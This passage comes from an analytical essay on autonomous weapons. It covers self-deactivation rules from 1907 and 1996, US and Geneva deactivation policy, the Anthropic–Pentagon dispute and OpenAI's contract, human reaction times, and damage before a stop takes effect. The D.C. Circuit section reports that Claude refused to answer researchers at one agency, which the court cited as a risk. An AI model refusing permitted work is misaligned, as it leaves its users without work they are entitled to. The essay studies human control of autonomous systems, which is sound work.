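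Self-deactivation is useful because it doesn't depend on a mechanism working at the last moment. A self-destruct timer can jam or its detonator can fail, but an electrically fired mine cannot fire once its battery is dead. A drone is partly self-deactivating because it can no longer search for targets once its battery is flat, but its warhead may have a separate power source or a mechanical fuse and can remain dangerous on the ground.

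### The 1907 rules for sea mines and torpedoes

Governments have required weapons to become harmless on their own since before weapons contained computers. During the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, both navies laid mines that later drifted into shipping lanes. Hague Convention VIII of 1907 addressed this with rules on how navies could build and use mines and torpedoes.

The 1907 Hague Convention on submarine mines prohibited drifting contact mines unless they became harmless within an hour after the person who laid them lost control of them. Anchored mines had to become harmless as soon as they broke free of their moorings, and torpedoes once they had missed their target.

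In each case, the weapon has left the situation its user had in mind. An anchored mine blocks a particular channel, but if a storm snaps its cable, it could drift anywhere. The convention allowed the mine to stay dangerous in the channel but required it to become safe once it broke loose. Supporters of the middle position want something similar from a drone that leaves its search area.

The rules had weaknesses that also affect current proposals. Governments without suitable mines promised to convert their stocks "as soon as possible", with no deadline. The convention also set no maximum failure rate, so it provided no standard for judging whether a mechanism was reliable enough.

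### The 1996 limits for scattered landmines

Governments were much more exact in Amended Protocol II of 1996, the part of the CCW that deals with landmines. It allows armed forces to scatter anti-personnel mines from aircraft or artillery only if the mines meet two design limits. No more than 10% of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup that deactivates it, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days.

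If an army scatters 10,000 of these mines and all of them activate:

- After 30 days, at most 1,000 may have failed to self-destruct.
- After 120 days, at most 10 may still function as mines.

If the full 1,000 failed to self-destruct, the backup would have to disable at least 990 of them, or 99%. The two failure rates multiply to give the overall limit (0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001). If a better self-destruct mechanism failed on only 200 mines, the backup could fail on 10 of them, or 5%.

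An army can meet a strict limit on the overall failure rate with a fairly unreliable self-destruct mechanism, as long as the backup still works when the first mechanism fails. If the same manufacturing fault tended to disable both, multiplying their separate failure rates would not give the overall rate.

Even if the mines met both limits, the field would not be safe to walk through. Up to 990 dead mines, which still contain explosives, could be lying among 10 live ones, and a farmer cannot tell which are which. The limits apply to how manufacturers design and build the mines, but some self-destructing munitions have performed much worse in war than in tests.

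The protocol is less strict about scattered anti-vehicle mines. It requires them to have an effective self-destruct or self-neutralisation mechanism, with a backup, only "to the extent feasible", and it sets no numerical limits for them.

The time limits for landmines would be far too long for a drone that flies for an hour, but the same method could work for drones. A government could require that no more than one drone in 1,000 remain able to attack ten minutes after its deadline, and set another limit for live warheads on the ground. Testers could check limits like these much more easily than they could check whether a weapon is "appropriately" controllable.

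### American policy

In February 2020 the US Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for artificial intelligence. The fifth, "governable", calls for "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". The Defense Innovation Board, an advisory body, had suggested wording that mentioned both human and automated disengagement, but the Department's version doesn't specify who or what should disengage or deactivate a system.

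The principle applies to all the Department's AI, from logistics programs to weapons. It sets no response time and requires no particular mechanism. It also depends on recognising unintended behaviour, which is hard when the software works as written but a civilian lorry matches its stored description of a target.

Under the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the intended time and area must end it or get further input from an operator before continuing. If jamming has cut the link to the operator, the weapon must end the engagement, though it might still be able to begin another within its limits.

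The Department must test these functions under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. Senior officials then check the results before the Department fields any autonomous weapon that needs their approval. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this senior review, but not the legal review, when the military need is urgent. The waiver is understandable in a war, but it could let the Department skip some scrutiny just when it is fielding weapons fastest.

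These requirements are all departmental policy, which the executive branch can change without Congress. The White House had ordered an update that was still outstanding at the end of September 2026, so it was unclear whether the requirements would change.

### The deactivation clause in Geneva

The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS would have put similar requirements in an international text. Under it, states should ensure that autonomous weapons "can be deactivated in a timely manner and/or incorporate" mechanisms for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation.

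The "and/or" makes this weaker than it appears. A drone that accepts a stop command but has no backup would qualify, even though jamming could make it impossible to stop. So would a drone with a self-destruct timer and no stop command, which nobody could call off before the timer ran out. The ICRC's own proposal is stricter on both points.

The clause was still in the draft when the experts began their last session on 31 August 2026. The next day, Human Rights Watch's statement *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) listed the ability to deactivate or neutralise a weapon among the points in the draft that governments should keep. In August, the ICRC had also urged the experts to retain every existing element.

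According to the United Nations transcript, China's delegate wanted the clause to read instead that, when developing these weapons, "appropriate deactivation and self-destruction capabilities should be incorporated as needed". The delegate argued that capabilities and situations vary, and that some small weapons already deactivate themselves when they lose their connection. China's wording sensibly makes the stopping mechanism part of the design from the start. But it drops the demand for timely deactivation, and "as needed" would let each government decide that a weapon didn't need the mechanism.

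The larger disagreement was over whether any of the measures should be compulsory. The clause belonged to a list that also covered the chain of command, operational limits and changes to mission parameters. Israel called these practical tools for particular circumstances and wanted the text to introduce them as measures that states "can include, where appropriate". Canada said that states were not already obliged to take these measures, or to take all of them together. Bangladesh objected that optional wording would let states choose whether to adopt essential safeguards, and Pakistan did not want governments to pick only some measures from the list.

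The ICRC replied that the measures were already a minimum. The draft set no maximum area or duration, and the deactivation clause required only that users be able to deactivate a weapon, not that they do so in any particular case. This reading of the text seems right to me. A government could comply and still leave every difficult decision to its commanders. Ukraine, which is fighting a war with large numbers of drones, also supported keeping the measures and cited parallels going back to the Hague agreements of 1907.

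Singapore objected to a proposal that people should retain the capacity to act on their judgement throughout a weapon's operation. Its delegate said this was impossible for air defences facing threats that arrive within seconds. Norway answered that the proposal did not require constant control, only that people be able to apply a judgement whenever the law requires one. The two positions are close, but they conflict if the law requires a new judgement during those few seconds.

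The chair left open whether the listed measures should be compulsory. Norway praised his opening line for the list because it made them neither mandatory nor optional. That wording may have helped the experts reach agreement, but an engineer would struggle to learn from it whether a weapon must have an off switch.

It is unconfirmed whether the deactivation clause survived. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists the experts' final report as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, but a search did not turn up its text. The available evidence suggests that the clause probably survived in some form:

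- On 3 September the chair went through the main changes in a revised draft, according to another United Nations transcript. He described several changes to the list of measures and did not mention removing deactivation.
- After the report's adoption, Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) criticised the removal of references to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Deactivation was not among the losses it named.
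- The chair later told a preparatory meeting that the final report specified how people exercise control and included "relevant measures", as the United Nations transcript of that meeting records.

Governments were still negotiating after 3 September, and Austria complained at the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. The final text may not include the clause. If it does, the wording could be the December version, China's or something else.

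The report also had limited legal force. According to the United Nations, Türkiye stated just before the experts adopted it that it created no new legal obligations. Russia said afterwards that states should decide for themselves on the form and methods of human control. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the two-year mandate governments agreed in November lets the experts recommend whether the eventual instrument should be binding. The 1996 rules on scattered anti-personnel mines remain much more precise about stopping a weapon than anything governments have publicly agreed for autonomous drones.

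## Why many developers and governments refuse to remove the weapons

Many governments and arms makers reject any general rule that would take the weapons off autonomous machines. Some also resist compulsory limits on the armed ones. They give seven main reasons:

- Some attacks come too fast for people to respond, as Singapore argued about air defences.
- Jamming cuts a drone off from its pilot, so a drone that cannot finish its attack alone may be useless.
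- Armies have too few soldiers, and autonomy lets each soldier do more.
- A country that disarms its machines may fail to deter a rival that keeps them armed.
- Machines might attack more precisely than people do, and so kill fewer civilians.
- The law of war already covers these weapons.
- Elected governments, not the companies that supply them, should decide what to arm.

Ukraine has a pressing shortage of soldiers because Russia can draw on a much larger population. A pilot normally flies one attack drone at a time, but could send out several if the drones found their own way and their own targets. In January 2023 Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's minister for digital transformation, told the Associated Press that fully autonomous killer drones were "a logical and inevitable next step". An unarmed ground robot can spare soldiers a dangerous job by taking ammunition forward and bringing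 the wounded back, but it cannot hold a trench.

The companies that build these systems mostly defend arming them without calling for people to be removed from the decision to kill. Brandon Tseng, a co-founder of the American company Shield AI, whose software flies military aircraft without a pilot, told TechCrunch in 2024 that "no one wants" weapons that make the final decision to kill. Palmer Luckey, founder of the American arms maker Anduril, was less categorical in a talk at Pepperdine University a few days later. He asked what moral high ground there was in a landmine that can't distinguish a school bus full of children from a Russian tank.

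Luckey is right that a mine that could tell civilians from military targets would be better than one that couldn't. But most governments have banned anti-personnel mines, so being better than a mine is a low standard. An army choosing a weapon today would more often compare an autonomous drone with a piloted one.

The German company Helsing announced its HX-2 strike drone in December 2024. Helsing promised that the drone could search for and engage targets without a signal, and that a human operator would stay "in or on the loop" for all critical decisions. These promises are hard to keep together, because an operator who has no signal to the drone cannot veto its decisions.

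### Would machines make fewer mistakes than soldiers?

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, made the best-known argument for precision in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) and *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010). He started from how badly people behave in war. In a 2006 US Army survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq, about one in ten admitted to mistreating civilians, for example by hitting them or needlessly damaging their property.

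Arkin thought that a robot could eventually do better than a soldier. It does not need to protect itself, so when a car approaches a checkpoint it can wait to find out whether the driver is a bomber or just lost. It does not feel fear or want revenge for a dead friend. It can combine information from more sensors than a soldier can, and it could record crimes that soldiers might cover up for one another.

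Arkin also designed a safeguard called an ethical governor. The robot's targeting software proposes an attack, and a separate program checks the proposal against encoded rules of war and estimates the harm to civilians. If a rule forbids the attack, the program blocks it. He expected the robots to make some mistakes but to break the law less often than soldiers do, and he favoured a moratorium on using them until they reached that standard.

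The American and Russian governments have both claimed that autonomy can reduce the harm weapons cause. In a 2018 paper on humanitarian benefits, the United States told the Geneva experts that automating the selection and engagement of targets could reduce harm to civilians. It also listed self-destruct mechanisms as a benefit of autonomy. According to a United Nations transcript, Russia's delegate told a meeting in September 2026 that autonomous weapons had "big advantages" that could significantly reduce the negative impact of their use, but he gave no figures.

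Arkin's argument has two problems. The governor can check only the facts that the robot's sensors and software give it, so if the software classifies a surrendering soldier as an attacker, the governor will apply the rules for attackers to him. Also, the robot's greatest advantage, that it can safely wait, does not depend on autonomy, because the pilot of a remotely operated drone is also in no danger from the car at the checkpoint. Pilots still get tired, angry and careless, so Arkin's argument still has some force, but it is weaker when the robot is compared with a drone pilot than with a frightened nineteen-year-old carrying a rifle.

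Combat figures from Ukraine show that guidance software helps drones hit their targets. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, reported in February 2025 that 60% to 80% of Ukraine's small piloted attack drones failed to reach their targets. A month later, Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies wrote that autonomous navigation had raised the success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. By her account, an attack that used to take eight or nine drones then took one or two.

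These estimates are based on reports from people close to the fighting, and nobody ran a controlled trial. Soldiers may use the better drones on easier targets or in better weather, and developers benefit from high numbers. Still, the gap is so large that at least part of it is probably real.

But the figures count every drone that reached its target, even if the pilot chose the wrong target. Suppose pilots choose the wrong target 5% of the time. If they launch 100 drones and 20 hit, one of those hits will on average be a mistake. If guidance raises the number of hits to 80, four will be mistakes. The share of mistaken hits is still 5%, but the army needs only a quarter as many drones to get the same number of hits. Bystanders would also benefit because fewer drones would crash elsewhere with a live warhead.

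In both sets of figures, a person usually picked the target and the software only helped the drone reach it. Hit rates like these are therefore much better evidence for terminal guidance than for letting a machine choose targets. Testing Arkin's claim would require comparing how often autonomous weapons and human operators hit the wrong target in similar conditions, and no armed force appears to have published that comparison.

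### Is existing law enough?

Opponents of a ban say that existing law is enough. International humanitarian law already requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid excessive harm to civilians and take precautions, whatever weapon they use. An army that cannot use an autonomous weapon within those rules may not use it at all. A ban, they argue, would therefore only prohibit uses that are already lawful.

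Russia holds this view most firmly. At the September 2026 meeting, its delegate accepted that international law applies fully to weapons that use AI and that human control helps ensure compliance. But he saw no "convincing arguments" for additional restrictions or prohibitions. Russia wants each state to choose its own forms of control.

The United States is less absolute. Its delegate asked for more work on how existing rules apply to autonomous weapons and for states to share information voluntarily about their practice. The delegate also acknowledged that the experts had run out of time to agree on when a modified weapon needs a new legal review. This question matters for software, which an army might update every week.

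At the March session in Geneva, the ICRC answered that a new text should clarify how the rules apply to autonomous weapons and add specific measures for the problems they raise, rather than only restate the law (quoted in Varella, 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*). For example, the duty to cancel an attack on civilians does not settle how long a drone may search before the commander's original judgement is out of date. Two armies could give very different answers while each believed it was obeying the law.

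Varella, who works for a women's peace organisation that campaigns for a ban, reports that some delegations objected to "human control" because the phrase is not in existing law, and that the United States proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. That wording requires less than control does, because a commander can show good faith and care by thinking honestly about a launch even if nobody can influence the weapon afterwards. Pakistan replied that states should ask whether a safeguard addresses present-day problems, not whether its words already appear in a treaty.

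By September the American delegate was praising the experts' agreed paragraphs on "control and human judgment", so the United States had accepted the word "control" in some form. Austria still warned that there would be a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations" unless states agreed on something clearer.

Past practice also counts against Russia's position. States wrote specific protocols on mines and blinding lasers even though the general rules already applied to them, evidently because they thought those rules left too much to each army's judgement. Opponents of a new rule can answer that states restricted mines after seeing what they did to civilians, whereas a rule on autonomous weapons would have to anticipate harms and might prohibit something useful. India made a related point when it asked that any framework avoid stigmatising new technologies and take account of states'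 different security situations.

Autonomous weapons are already subject to existing law, but it is hard to tell what that law requires of a particular drone, because the governments that defend it also say that the details are unsettled or should be left to them.

### Google gives up its weapons pledge

For several years some technology companies set stricter limits than governments did. Google promised in 2018 not to design or deploy AI for weapons or other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people. Its employees had protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage.

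On 4 February 2025 Google removed that promise from its AI principles. In a blog post the same day, senior vice-president James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory, described a global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead. The revised principles promise "appropriate human oversight" and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

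The change allows Google to consider weapons projects case by case, where before it had ruled them all out. It does not mean that Google has built an autonomous weapon. Manyika and Hassabis's argument about competition might justify working with democratic armed forces on projects such as translation, logistics or cyber defence, but it does not by itself explain why Google had to drop its explicit limit on weapons.

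### Anthropic's two exceptions

A year later the American AI company Anthropic refused to give up a much narrower limit. Its product Claude is a large language model, a program that learns patterns from enormous amounts of text and can answer questions, write software or carry out tasks. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the undisputed facts.

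American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The company's terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these exclusions and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model, so it relied on the Pentagon to honour them, much as Boston Dynamics relies on buyers of its robot dogs.

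In autumn 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". The company agreed to drop most of its restrictions but not those two. On 9 January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into every contract for AI services. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft clauses with Under Secretary Emil Michael over the winter.

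Anthropic's objection to fully autonomous weapons was mainly about reliability. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) called partially autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine "vital to the defense of democracy" and conceded that fully autonomous ones "may prove critical" for national defence. But he argued that frontier AI systems, the most capable current models, "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He also thought such weapons needed guardrails that did not yet exist. He had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the models more reliable, but it had not accepted.

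Anthropic would therefore change its position if the models improved and the guardrails existed, and it was not asking anyone to take weapons off machines permanently. His objection to mass surveillance was different, because he thought it was wrong however well the software worked.

Amodei published no error rates with this statement, and his claim covers only models like Claude. A Phalanx gun or a radar-seeking drone does not run on a language model, so its narrower software could be reliable enough for its job even if he is right. The claim matters most for weapons that would use a general model to interpret a confusing scene or decide between targets.

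### The "supply chain risk" designation

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to the court's account, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the Department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier whose products might expose it to dangers such as sabotage. He also warned he might use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei pointed out that Hegseth was treating Anthropic as a danger to national security and Claude as essential to it.

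He refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and wrote that decisions about how the military fights belong to the commander-in-chief and the leaders he appoints. Hegseth announced Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk and demanded "full, unrestricted access" for "every LAWFUL purpose". His post is reproduced in *Defense secretary Pete Hegseth designates Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Nguyen, 2026). Hegseth also declared that companies doing business with the military could not do business with Anthropic.

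Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* replied that the government had never before publicly applied the label to an American company and that, as far as the company knew, its two exceptions had not affected a single government mission. The formal letter arrived on 4 March and was narrower than Hegseth's announcement. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, read the letter as restricting the use of Claude only as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. He apologised for the tone of a leaked internal post about the dispute and offered to keep supplying the models at nominal cost while the military found a replacement.

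### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day of the deadline. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines", one of which forbids using the company's technology to direct autonomous weapons systems.

The published contract clause is looser. It lets the Department use the system "for all lawful purposes", but the system "will not be used to independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The clause doesn't prohibit that use when none of these requires human control.

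OpenAI maintained that the contract held the Department to the laws and policies in force when it was signed, even if they changed later. Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, argue that it did not. American courts normally take "lawful" to mean lawful at the time somebody acts. In a 1996 case, the Supreme Court held that savings banks whose contracts required them to comply with applicable statutes had to obey new laws as they arose. A company that wants to fix the law at the date of signing needs an explicit clause, and even that might not bind the government. The part of the contract that OpenAI published contains no such clause.

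Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI noted that the Department "can, of course, change its own policies whenever it wants". The full contract might contain stronger terms than those OpenAI published, but OpenAI had a strong incentive to publish the strongest ones.

Freezing the rules would not have changed much, because the clause cites the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, which already permits autonomous weapons that pass testing and review.

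OpenAI's better argument is that the agreement covers only models in the cloud, on computers that OpenAI can monitor, and not models installed on a drone or vehicle. The company concluded that its models could not power a fully autonomous weapon, since that would require software on the weapon itself. OpenAI also keeps control of its own safety software and has staff with security clearances involved in the work.

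This is a real obstacle for a drone that has to work through jamming, but less of one where the link is good. A model in a data centre could in principle choose a target and send the coordinates to a missile battery, with no AI on the missile. Whether that counts as directing a weapon depends on how much the officer between the model and the battery decides. OpenAI's monitoring could detect such a use, which Anthropic's usage terms could not, and OpenAI could then end the contract.

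The wording OpenAI added to the agreement on 2 March dealt only with domestic surveillance. In July it published principles that repeat the ban on directing autonomous weapons but omit the qualification about law and policy, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which also reports that OpenAI supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses of AI.

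### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because the Pentagon had designated it under two different statutes. One went to a federal district court in California and the other to the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court was unwilling to manage how the Pentagon obtained "vital AI technology during an active military conflict".

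The two courts then reached opposite results on much the same facts:

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Date and result | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the government, by two judges to one |
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, on risks from an "adversary" | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, on risks from "any person" |
| Does the supplier need a hostile motive? | Yes | No |
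| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Effect | Permanent injunction against that designation | The other designation stays in force |

The judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, violating the First Amendment. The judge noted that the government's whole rationale was a four-page memorandum, which officials wrote after two of the three measures it was meant to justify. The government had also dropped its main claim, that Anthropic might have a secret way into models already running on military systems. Soon after the designation, the Pentagon was still negotiating with the company and told it "we are very close here".

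The D.C. Circuit asked only whether Hegseth's judgement was reasonable. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would breach its terms. The Pentagon feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. The dissenting judge thought this statute also required malicious intent.

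The refusals are weaker evidence than they seem, because the agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, not the one for national security customers, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. The majority's broader point is harder to dismiss. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), which is critical of the ruling, reports that the court found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. But this would be true of every company that trains a model for the Pentagon, including OpenAI.

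At the hearing in May, two judges had already treated Claude's unpredictability as a reason to consider it a risk. One of them, Neomi Rao, called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Amodei had cited much the same unpredictability to argue that nobody should put such a model in charge of a weapon. Unpredictability is surely a stronger reason to keep a model out of an autonomous weapon than to remove it from office computers.

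On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. A week later, 17 former national security officials supported the request, arguing that no company could keep its products safe if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked might lead to a designation (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the court had still not decided, and Morse thought it would probably agree to rehear the case (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

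In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the Pentagon was about to finish transferring its classified AI work to other suppliers. At the start of December 2026, Anthropic had won its case against one designation but was still excluded under the other. Neither court had ruled on whether language models are reliable enough for autonomous weapons.

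### Who should decide what to arm?

The claim behind the lawsuits is that elected governments should make these decisions. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* bases this claim on accountability, since voters can remove a president but not the chief executive of an AI company. The institute adds that a supplier that can withhold or alter a critical technology creates a risk for the military even if it means no harm. A general who plans an operation around a model needs to know that it will still work when the operation begins.

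Anthropic agreed with most of this. Amodei wrote that the Department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and denied ever objecting to a particular operation. He distinguished vetoing operations from refusing to sell a product for a purpose it was not fit for. Similarly, aircraft makers set safe speed limits for their planes without commanding the air force. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic also objected to surveillance on moral grounds and said that giving up its limits would betray its founding purpose. A company with such views might well add more limits later.

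The accountability argument gives the Pentagon good reason to choose another supplier, and the California judge agreed that the Pentagon was free to do so. The argument also supports a rule that suppliers must state their limits in advance and may not withdraw a model during an operation. It does not show that every company must provide its product for every lawful use, or that the government may punish a company that declines.

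Letting elected governments decide is also different from letting the Pentagon decide. Congress has passed no general law on when a weapon may choose its own targets. The rules are mostly departmental policy, so a contract for "any lawful use" lets the same officials write the rules and use the weapons. Some critics of autonomous weapons also want to take the decision away from companies, but because they doubt that companies can restrain governments. Varella cites an article in which Jessica Dorsey, Elke Schwarz and other academics argue that companies cannot be the last check on unreasonable government demands. Varella wants binding international law instead. An elected government could adopt such a law, and could also decide to remove the weapons.

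### Commercial motives

Companies that sell armed autonomous machines have a financial interest in defending them. Anduril raised $2.5 billion from investors in June 2025, and a ban on its weapons would cost those investors a great deal. That doesn't make the company's claims about performance false, but it is a good reason to check them.

The evidence about Google's motive is circumstantial. In July 2025, five months after dropping its pledge, Google received a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million, as did OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's company xAI. The timing fits a commercial motive, but it also fits the motive Google gave, since a company that sincerely wanted to help democracies compete would seek the same contracts. Anthropic kept its two exceptions and still received an agreement, so in 2025 a company did not have to accept every military use to get one.

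OpenAI gained business on the same day its competitor Anthropic lost it. But OpenAI also told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply chain risk, and asked it to offer all AI companies the same terms, which would have reduced OpenAI's advantage.

Anthropic presented the D.C. Circuit with evidence that the designation that followed its refusal could cost it hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in cancelled contracts. This makes it unlikely that the company refused simply to protect its profits, although a reputation for safety may also help it attract customers and staff.

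Ukraine's experience is the best evidence that armed autonomy has military value. Its army pays for armed drones and relies on them to survive, so it suffers directly if manufacturers exaggerate what the drones can do. It has kept buying drones with terminal guidance, which suggests that the software is useful when the enemy jams the pilot's signal.

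## Is there time for a person to step in?

Singapore's objection about air defences depends on how many seconds a crew has. For a ship at sea, the height of its radar and the speed and height of the missile mostly determine that time.

### A time budget for a warship

A ship's radar cannot detect a low-flying missile until it comes over the horizon. A common approximation gives the distance in kilometres as 4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height), with both heights in metres. For a radar 25 metres above the water and a missile flying at 5 metres, the distance is about 30 kilometres. A missile travelling at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, covers this in 100 seconds, and one travelling at 900 metres per second covers it in 33 seconds.

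Suppose the crew needs 8 seconds to notice the missile, 15 to understand what it is, 12 to decide and 5 to act. These invented figures add up to 40 seconds. Against the slower missile, the crew would fire 60 seconds before impact, with the missile still 18 kilometres away. An interceptor averaging 900 metres per second would meet it 15 seconds later, early enough for a second shot if the interceptor missed. The faster missile would hit the ship about seven seconds before the crew was ready to fire.

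A captain who wants to stop the faster missile therefore has to switch on an automatic mode before the missile appears. Paul Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, accepts this case for autonomy, although he is wary of most others. He counted at least 30 countries with defensive weapons that a person supervises but that can fire without waiting for approval.

The argument from speed is much weaker against slower targets. A propeller-driven drone flying at 50 metres per second would take ten minutes to cover the same 30 kilometres, though a radar might not detect such a small object that far away. Scharre sees little need for autonomous weapons against people on foot, because an operator can approve a shot in much less time than attackers take to run to a position.

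Vetoing a shot can be harder than approving one. If an automatic system mistakes an airliner for a missile and fires 10 seconds after detecting it, and the interceptor takes 15 seconds to arrive, the supervisor has 25 seconds to complete the four steps that took the crew 40 seconds. The supervisor would reach the off switch too late, even though the switch works.

People can sometimes act much faster than this. Scharre describes an American aircrew in the 1999 Kosovo war guiding a weapon by camera towards a suspected radar in Serbia. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture sharpened and showed what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the officer steered the weapon into an empty field. He had needed about nine seconds, but he was already watching the video and flying the weapon by hand.

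Understanding a fault can also take far longer than 15 seconds. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a repair tag hid an indicator light, so operators took eight minutes to discover that somebody had left an emergency cooling valve closed. They took two hours and 20 minutes to find another valve stuck open. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes control as a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and lists too little reaction time among the ways people lose it. The Three Mile Island operators reacted within seconds, but they had misunderstood the state of the plant.

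### Harm done before the stop takes effect

A stop that comes too late for the first victim can still save others. The number of attacks before it takes effect is the rate of attack multiplied by the delay:

attacks before the stop = machines × attacks per machine per second × delay in seconds

Suppose 20 machines each attack once every 10 seconds. If an order to stop takes a minute to work, they make 120 attacks in that time. Cutting the delay to 15 seconds reduces this to 30. But if each machine carries only four rounds, all 20 run out after 40 seconds and 80 attacks, so an order that takes a minute to work would come too late to prevent any of them.

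Scharre, who worked on autonomous weapons policy at the Pentagon, argues that the danger of an autonomous weapon depends more on its "damage potential" than on its error rate. Damage potential is the damage a malfunctioning machine could do before a person could correct it. It depends on the size of the warhead, the speed of attack, the ammunition, the area the weapon can reach and the delay before a person can step in.

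Suppose a force with piloted weapons makes one wrong attack in every 100 operations and notices the mistake before making another. A force with autonomous weapons has a serious fault in only one operation in 1,000, but each fault causes 120 wrong attacks before anyone stops it. Over 1,000 operations, the force with piloted weapons would make about 10 wrong attacks and the force with autonomous weapons about 120, even though something went wrong in only a tenth as many of its operations.

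Scharre compares weapons that could use the same sensor and software to hunt radars. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that its crew already knows about or suspects. The Harpy, a loitering munition, can search for more than two and a half hours, over 30 times as long, so there are more chances for the same fault to make it attack a wrong target. Either weapon can destroy only one target, and the crew can decline to launch another. A hypothetical autonomous drone carrying several missiles could repeat the mistake until it ran out of missiles.

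The danger grows if many machines share the fault. Scharre thinks it extremely unlikely that thousands of soldiers would make the same mistake in the same way at the same time, but machines running the same software could all fail in the same way. He was reasoning largely from accidents in other complex technologies, because autonomous weapons, he wrote, "generally do not exist". His argument shows how bad a failure could be, but it can't be used to estimate how likely one is.

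Testing does not settle that either, because small risks add up over many uses, as in Wallach's example of 100 drone launches. A weapon that attacks friendly forces in one encounter out of 10,000 might look safe to the officials approving it, but over two million encounters it would attack them about 200 times.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

A trading firm's collapse shows how quickly losses can mount while people look for the fault. Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, installed new trading software in the summer of 2012 but missed one of its eight servers. When the market opened on 1 August, incoming orders activated an old function on that server. The function kept sending orders to buy and sell because it no longer tracked which incoming orders it had already filled.

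The US Securities and Exchange Commission found in 2013 that a fault in Knight's trading system turned 212 customer orders into about four million trades in roughly 45 minutes. Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. If the losses had built up evenly and the staff had stopped the system after five minutes, the firm would have lost about $50 million.

Knight's staff had every reason to stop the trading, and nobody was jamming their connection, but they did not understand what was wrong. An internal system had sent 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but the firm had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. Staff then removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working properly, which activated the old function on those servers too.

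Knight's staff knew their own system and had no enemy trying to deceive them, but they still made the problem worse. A simple way to halt everything would have been more useful than an accurate diagnosis. But in a battle, halting everything may switch off a defence the crew needs.

### How many machines can one person supervise?

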